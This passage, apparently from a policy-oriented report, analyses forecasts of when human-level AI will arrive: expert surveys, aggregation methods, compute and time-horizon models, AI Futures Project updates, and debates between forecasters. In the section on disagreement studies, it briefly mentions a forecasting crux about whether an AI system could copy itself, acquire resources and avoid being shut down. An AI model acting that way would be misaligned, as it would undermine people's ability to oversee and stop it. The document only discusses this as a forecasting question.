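Between the first survey and the last, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, of which only eight are due to the passage of time. Most of the change happened after 2022. Researchers had a good reason to change their minds, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the second survey and the third. But for 32 narrower tasks that both surveys covered, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. This suggests that researchers base their HLMI dates more on a general impression of AI progress than on combining forecasts for particular abilities.

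### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives three points on a probability distribution rather than the whole distribution. Half name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then averaged the curves by taking the mean probability for each year.

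Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few respondents give very distant dates. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the median time to an even chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310 years.

A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so the fitted curves generally can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with a curve that matches every point, the combined forecast hardly changed.

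The choice between the mean and the median matters more. Suppose three experts give a 1%, 10% and 70% chance of arrival by 2040. The mean is 27% and the median 10%. If the same three give 30%, 95% and 99% for 2100, the mean is 75% and the median 95%. The median is lower than the mean for 2040 and higher for 2100, so it produces a more confident forecast from the same answers. Adamczewski used the median, mainly for convenience, and had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He also combined the HLMI question with one about the automation of all occupations.

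| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

An official could cite the survey as giving a 50% chance by 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski found that the curve with the earliest date has had far more publicity than the curve for occupations, and recommends quoting the dates by which the probability reaches 20% and 80% instead of any single year.

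### Tasks, occupations and the form of the question

The question about occupations is when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, one could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the published 50% date was 2116 (2110 in Adamczewski's recalculation), about 70 years after the date for HLMI. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the dates were 2098 for full automation and 2042 for HLMI, still 56 years apart.

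This is strange because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap can't come from asking two different kinds of people, because AI Impacts assigns questions at random, as its *FAQ* explains. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science will continue undisturbed. People who get the other question start by considering truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then try to think of a job that machines would take over last, which may make the difficulties more vivid. They may also think of physical work, or answer about what employers will adopt rather than what is feasible.

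Asking for years rather than probabilities also has a large effect. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, the median respondent asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance said in 20 years, but the median respondent asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years said 30%. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. A ministry that commissioned its own survey could move the result by 17 years by choosing one form over the other.

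The wording of a question also affects what researchers say about AI's dangers. In 2024 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year before. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question, according to Portfolio. These results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. But a politician could quote either result as evidence of what AI researchers think.

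### Who answers

Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. The previous survey, reported in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), had a 15% response rate, and a reader had already objected that researchers who see little danger in AI may not bother to open such a survey. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That makes a large bias less likely, though worried people within every group could still have been more likely to reply.

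The mix of respondents can affect the dates. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. These researchers also see the strongest models before release.

The 2024 answers are now two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a newer but much smaller survey of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% thought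 that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, these figures could easily be off by eight percentage points or more. Even so, when about a fifth of respondents believe AGI already exists and other researchers expect to wait decades for it, they probably have different events in mind.

### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

A combined forecast mixes two things: each person's own doubt, and the disagreement between people. One can separate them by splitting the variance. Take the two advisers from earlier who gave transformative AI a 10% and a 60% chance within five years. Their average is 35%, and the variance of a yes-or-no event with that probability is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. It has two parts:

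- within the advisers: the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.4, which is 0.165
- between them: the variance of 0.1 and 0.6 around their average, which is 0.25² = 0.0625.

So 73% of the uncertainty would remain even if the minister knew which adviser to believe. If both advisers had said 35%, all of it would remain. If one had said 0% and the other 70%, the average would be the same, but more than half of the variance would come from their disagreement.

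In the AI Impacts data, individual experts are very uncertain and also disagree widely with each other. Adamczewski estimates that the median expert's 20% and 80% dates for full automation are 55 years apart. A quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Respondents may not realize how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

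### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that questions the same people repeatedly. Unlike a series of surveys with new respondents each time, it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. Its monthly surveys began in 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

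The experts disagree with one another roughly as much as the conference authors do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes early survey results on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, and the least optimistic quarter gave it 30%. (OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported.) The median expert also expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

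*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's AGI forecasts from spring 2026. For this question, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Conditional on that happening, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

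The "if" makes these dates sound earlier than they are. Experts who assumed that AGI would arrive put a quarter of the probability before 2039, half before 2050 and three quarters before 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives at all gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall even chance therefore falls in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same people.)

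This date is much later than the AI Impacts survey's date of 2042, which is odd because the panel's AGI ought to be easier to build than HLMI. It doesn't have to do physical work, and it can cost more than the people it replaces. The gap may be partly because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI researchers. The panel's question also requires most members to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take some time.

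Most panellists changed their forecasts only modestly over nine months. They twice forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

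Superforecasters are not consistently more sceptical than experts. Their forecast on the AGI question was slightly earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Records of past forecasts do not yet show which group's forecasts to rely on. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both groups had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with short timelines and people with long timelines had done about equally well.

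### Forecasting what other panellists will say

Some of the panel's questions have no objective answer, such as which of several scenarios the world most resembles in 2030, so the organizers asked people to predict what share of panellists would choose each scenario. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after criticism, notably from the blogger titotal. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most resembles the rapid scenario.

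The two statements differ because experts can forecast that the same share of panellists will choose the rapid scenario while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One expert might give rapid progress a 25% chance, and expect 90% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. This expert's forecast is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.01 ≈ 23%. Another might give rapid progress only a 10% chance, but expect panellists to disagree about what they see, with 80% choosing the rapid scenario if it happens and 17% if it doesn't. That forecast is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.17, also about 23%.

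The method has some value, because a vague event needs a judge and a panel is a reasonable one. But a ministry that wants the chance of the event has to ask for that too. The AGI question has less of this problem, because it is about the chance that a majority will agree, under a detailed definition.

### What economists expect to follow

Experts who agree on a timeline for AI could still disagree about its effects on the economy. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter by Klement, summarizes a 2026 study by Ezra Karger of the US Federal Reserve and colleagues. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast economic growth under three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which separates disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its effects.

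Under slow progress, every group expected essentially no extra growth. Under moderate progress, they expected an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Under rapid progress, they expected a substantial increase, but only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year. Klement concludes that economists, superforecasters and AI experts largely agree that the effects will be moderate at best. That is too strong for the rapid scenario, where Klement also reports enormous disagreement between people who expect AI to dominate the economy and people who expect great technical progress with little economic effect. For a finance ministry, the study is most useful for the slow and moderate scenarios, where the forecasts fall in a fairly narrow range. Even if the ministry knew that AI had advanced rapidly, it would still be unsure what to put in its budget.

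### When the two sides talk

People may disagree simply because they have not heard each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Lohn's reinterpretation with triplets used this study's figures. Most of the sceptical group were superforecasters, and all of the concerned group were specialists in the subject.

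The groups debated for weeks and then worked together to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

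The two groups were much closer when asked about severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon a disaster could happen and how complete it would be. A minister who heard only the figures for 2100 might wrongly think that the sceptics considered AI harmless.

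The study was small, and its participants already knew the subject well, so officials who have never heard the arguments might change their views more. But its results suggest that a few more meetings between experts are unlikely to give a government an agreed probability.

### Disagreement and justification

In the 2024 survey, the quartiles of the answers on the probability of extinction were 1%, 10% and 25%. The commentator Hanania infers from these answers, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. This is fair for the probability of extinction, and the disagreement leaves a government facing deep uncertainty.

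A probability could still be justified even though the researchers disagree. Knight's two men at the urn also disagreed about the chance of drawing red, and one of them had excellent grounds for his figure. Some of the AI researchers may likewise have better evidence than the rest, but the surveys don't show which ones because they record estimates without the reasons for them.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' extinction question. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect published surveys and other human writing in their training data, so their agreement adds little evidence. An official who asks several chatbots about the risk may get the false impression that people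 agree on it.

The wording effects are better evidence against relying on the numbers than the disagreement is. Someone whose answer depends on whether the question fixes the year or the probability probably had no settled figure beforehand. Some experts prefer not to give a figure. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it. A survey that accepts only numbers either excludes the third group or makes its members guess, which hides their Knightian uncertainty.

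Unstable answers can still be good enough for some decisions. Suppose the dangerous ability in the fictional ministry's table were HLMI, and "soon" meant within ten years. The ministry should Prepare if p is between 9% and 64%. In 2023 the median researcher who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 10%. Those who named years gave it a 10% chance within five years and 50% within twenty, so their figure for ten years lies between the two. Both answers lead to Prepare, although the first is only just above the 9% threshold. The choice of expert matters more, because at least 15% of those who gave probabilities said 0%, which leads to Wait.

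Before using any such figure, the ministry should ask what policy the experts assumed. A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to restrict AI, so their optimism is not a reason to leave it unrestricted. Suppose an expert thinks strict rules are 90% likely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% with them and 20% without. The expert's overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A minister who dropped the rules because of the 2.9% figure would, by the expert's own estimate, raise the risk to 20%.

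## Forecasting models and scenarios

Unlike a survey, a forecasting model calculates a date from explicit assumptions, so a ministry's staff can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. Most models of AI timelines estimate how much of some quantity an ability requires, how much of it developers have now, and how fast that amount is growing.

### Biological anchors

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on transformative AI, which for Cotra meant AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The quantity was computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, Cotra started from the human brain. The calculation had five steps:

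1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an equally capable AI with the methods of 2020.
3. Lower that requirement over time as better algorithms make training more efficient.
4. Project how much computation a developer could buy each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

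Nobody knows what counts as "training" a brain, so Cotra used six possible answers, called anchors, which Epoch AI summarizes. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation done over the course of evolution since the first neurons. Three more combine the brain's processing power with measurements of how much training AI systems of different sizes need. These three differ in whether the AI must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. The last uses the human genome.

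These answers are far apart. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave that anchor a weight of 5%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors, reserving 10% of the weight for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

A simplified version of the calculation shows what drives the date. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a constant factor g each year, then

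years to wait = log(required FLOP / 10²³) / log(g).

Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's inputs implied a g of about 3.6, and that data for 2020 to 2025 put it at 10.7.

| FLOP required | Wait from 2020 if g = 3.6 | Wait from 2020 if g = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 9 years | 5 years |
| 10³⁵ | 22 years | 12 years |
| 10⁴⁵ | 40 years | 21 years |

The compute requirement affects the forecast date less than its very wide range suggests. At the slower growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years. Keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes Cotra's result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The growth rate matters more because an error in it compounds every year.

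Cotra's median was in the early 2050s. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Correcting only this input raises g from 3.6 to about 8.3 and cuts the wait in the middle row from 22 years to 13. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't aim at it directly, as they can at a narrow test. Later research found that efficiency rises much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as this image-recognition task.

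Cotra had written that she had spent less time on this part than on the model's other three main parts. A later version by Tom Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox put the newer data into Davidson's version in 2025, the median became 2030.

Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. That is a sensible use, but the limits also depend on the growth rate. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of February 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, had warned that the model was probably overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had entered a range of growth rates, the forecast would have been wider, and officials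 would have seen a larger chance of early arrival.

### Extrapolating time horizons

Many later forecasts extrapolate from what AI systems can do, without relying on comparisons with the brain. METR, a US organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a stated success rate (usually 50% or 80%), measured in human working time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 in 2024 and every 135 in 2025.

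Suppose AI systems can do tasks that take a person eight hours, and the length of the tasks they can do doubles every 135 days. They will handle 16-hour tasks after 135 days and 32-hour tasks after 270. Reaching tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours requires log₂(2,000 / 8), or about eight, doublings, which take about 2.9 years.

A forecast of when AI will take over all coding at an AI company also depends on the time horizon this would require and whether the doubling time will change. In the table, the horizon starts at eight hours and first doubles after 135 days.

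| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 1.6 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| One working year | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Three working years | 3.5 years | 2.3 years | 5.5 years |

If the first doubling takes 135 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 135 / 0.1 = 1,350 days, so the horizon would pass every finite length within 3.7 years. The choice of required horizon then has little effect on the forecast date, but it can shift the date by years if doublings get slower. A few years of noisy data can't easily distinguish a doubling time that shrinks by 10% each time from one that is constant.

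A horizon measured on METR's tasks may also overstate what AI can do at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test tasks tend to be tidy because a computer must be able to mark them right or wrong. Naam cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, in which the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If Naam is right, forecasters should start from a shorter horizon or require a longer one, and either change makes the forecast date later.

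### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has built a model that includes the feedback Davidson added. As AI does more of the work of AI research, software improves faster, and better software produces more capable AI. The model passes through four stages:

- an automated coder, which a company would give up only after all its human software engineers
- a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI
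- AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks
- superintelligence.

The first version used METR's time horizons to date the automated coder. By August 2026 the group thought this had serious weaknesses, since nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its three authors therefore added two other methods. They favour one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, and

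log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The full model gives a somewhat earlier date, partly because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the work.

The required uplift has little effect on the forecast date, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The present uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. If the other two inputs stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027.

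Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The authors accept that employees probably exaggerate, but point out that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is increasing. However, the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a different kind of average, so part of the rise may come from the change in method.

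The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers. Each author weights the three methods, and the model mixes the resulting distributions. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight, because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would produce than how much revenue it would bring in or what time horizon it would have.

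Kokotajlo became more confident because the three methods gave similar dates even though he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but less so than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because he chose all the inputs and the methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about future computing power.

The authors don't simply report what the model gives. Eli Lifland moves the dates later because the model may contain unknown mistakes, as he did with an earlier model, and is glad that he did. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident, and lowered it to 60%. These are the adjustments for unknown flaws that Ngo's Knightian norms require. In August 2026 the results for the automated coder were:

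| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, while the 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Forecasts for later stages are even more uncertain. In January 2026, the 10th and 90th percentiles of one author's forecast for superintelligence were about 168 years apart. All the August forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. A government that expects to slow AI down, or expects others to, should assume later dates.

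### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

A scenario describes one possible future in detail, and its dates need not match its writers' median forecasts. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put the explosive growth of AI's abilities in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for this moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The group kept the earlier date because he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

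When the group published its new model at the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described this as a delay of about three years and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Readers who took the scenario's 2027 as Kokotajlo's earlier forecast would have overestimated how much he had changed his mind.

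The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project explained that the time horizon seemed to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the shorter requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂(3) × 4).

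A larger revision followed in November, after METR had investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI's abilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The public version leaves out some key findings, including the analysis of what might slow AI research down.

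Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group gives AI that can beat top experts at virtually all tasks a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

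They reached these dates partly with simple extrapolations. One extends the recent growth in AI's research taste, its judgment about which experiments are worth running, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the uplift that AI company staff report and gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The median date in those futures was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

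Keeping only the runs that match an observation is a reasonable way to learn from it. But if the observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, the remaining runs come from the model's extreme tail, which has had the least testing. The surprise may also mean that the model's structure is wrong, which discarding runs can't correct. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. The 1.7 figure may instead be too high. METR's range includes much smaller speed-ups, and one near the bottom would have been far less surprising. The agreement between the extrapolations does not rule this out, because several of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data.

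### Revisions that a forecaster could have predicted

Frequent revisions can look like a sign that forecasters don't know what they are doing, but a good forecaster should change a forecast when evidence arrives. What a rational forecaster should not be able to do is predict which way the forecast will move on average. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some ability by the end of 2030. There is a 25% chance that next year's test results will be impressive, which would raise the forecast to 70%, and a 75% chance that they will be disappointing, which would lower it to 30%. The average is

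0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40,

the same as the forecast today. If it came to 50%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 50%. In this example a fall is three times as likely as a rise, but it is also a third of the size. A few small moves in one direction therefore prove little, while a long drift suggests that someone is reacting too slowly.

The test applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date, not to the median, which moves later as time passes without an arrival. This may explain some of the change up to December 2025. A median moves earlier only if the forecaster sees evidence of faster progress than they expected.

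The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they don't show a steady drift over the whole period. All three revisions in 2026 went the same way, but that would happen a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. Forecasts across the field seem to have drifted more consistently. The date in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier every time, from 2061 to 2042, and successive versions of Cotra's model moved from 2053 to 2030. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, find the same shift in surveys, prediction markets and models. They think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence for earlier dates. The shift may also mean that forecasters have repeatedly underreacted, in which case today's dates are still too late. But AI may simply have produced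 a run of genuine surprises, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A more direct check is whether the evidence behind a revision was new. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi complains that many people should have changed their forecasts months before METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that their research was accelerating. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated that its research was moving at least 1.5 times as fast as before. People who changed their forecasts by several years in November had either ignored or distrusted such statements. Distrust was reasonable, since AI companies have an interest in seeming to advance quickly, and an outside investigation gave the claims more weight. thezvi thinks some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

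### A median of 2040 from the same evidence

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, knows the same evidence but expects longer timelines. In November 2026, seventeen days after the group's update, Erdil discussed it with Kokotajlo on a podcast. The host reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

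Erdil traces most of the difference to whether AI could keep improving its own software, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, until it had made many years' worth of progress in months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this "software-only singularity" is too weak to give it more than a 10–20% chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not, and expects AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly once progress accelerates.

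People can accept the same data and still forecast very different dates. Suppose the next doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take a little over two years. If each takes 20% more, because the easy discoveries come first, ten doublings take 13 years. The first doubling takes the same time in both cases, and the second takes about five months in one and seven in the other.

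Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about timelines. A minister who hears from both Erdil and Kokotajlo faces deep uncertainty by the RAND definition, because the two disagree about how AI progress works. But each has a precise view that events can test, unlike the adviser who says nobody can know.

On the podcast, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence for 2027, while Erdil predicted AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions can be used to check his view of those abilities, but they do little to separate the two forecasters' views, since Kokotajlo presumably expects AI to manage both as well. A more useful test would be an outcome that one of them thinks is much more likely than the other does.

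The arrival of AI more competent than any expert before 2029 is such a test, though a weak one. Suppose a minister trusts the two equally and takes Kokotajlo's figure to be 55%. If such AI has not arrived by then, the minister's trust in Kokotajlo's view should fall only from 50% to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.80) = 36%.

If it has arrived, trust should rise to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.20), or 73%, but by then it will be too late to prepare. Repeated measurements of how much AI speeds up research would be more useful, because the two views imply different trends well before the end point. Kokotajlo's forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, and if governments took that advice, late arrival would no longer count against the forecast.

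The minister may not have to settle the dispute before acting. Suppose the dangerous ability in the fictional ministry's table requires AI more competent than any expert, and "soon" means before 2029. The minister would then choose Prepare using Erdil's 20%, and would also choose it using Kokotajlo's figure unless that figure is above the 64% threshold for Restrict.

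## How forecasts of AI have scored against outcomes

It should be clear within a few years whether Kokotajlo or Erdil was closer to the truth. The outcomes of many older AI forecasts are already known, so a ministry can check their accuracy before relying on new ones.

### Early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Other forecasters expected progress to take longer than it did. Soon after the 1997 match, an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, but it took 19 years.

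Famous failed predictions are a poor sample because people remember them for being wrong. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to interest an audience but late enough that the forecaster avoids embarrassment if it doesn't happen. The experts' dates resembled those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. According to BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction due to artificial intelligence*, which seems to refer to this study, experts had been no more accurate than the public. The study could not fully establish that, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future.

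Lists of failed AGI predictions are also biased, because until AGI arrives they can include only predictions of dates that were too early. If AGI arrives in 2035, a prediction of 2050 will have been 15 years too late, but nobody can count that error yet. Questions about narrower abilities are a fairer test, because forecasts can already have proved too early or too late.

### The 2022 tournament

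The extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had closed. They covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

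Four of the AI results came as a surprise to most participants. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
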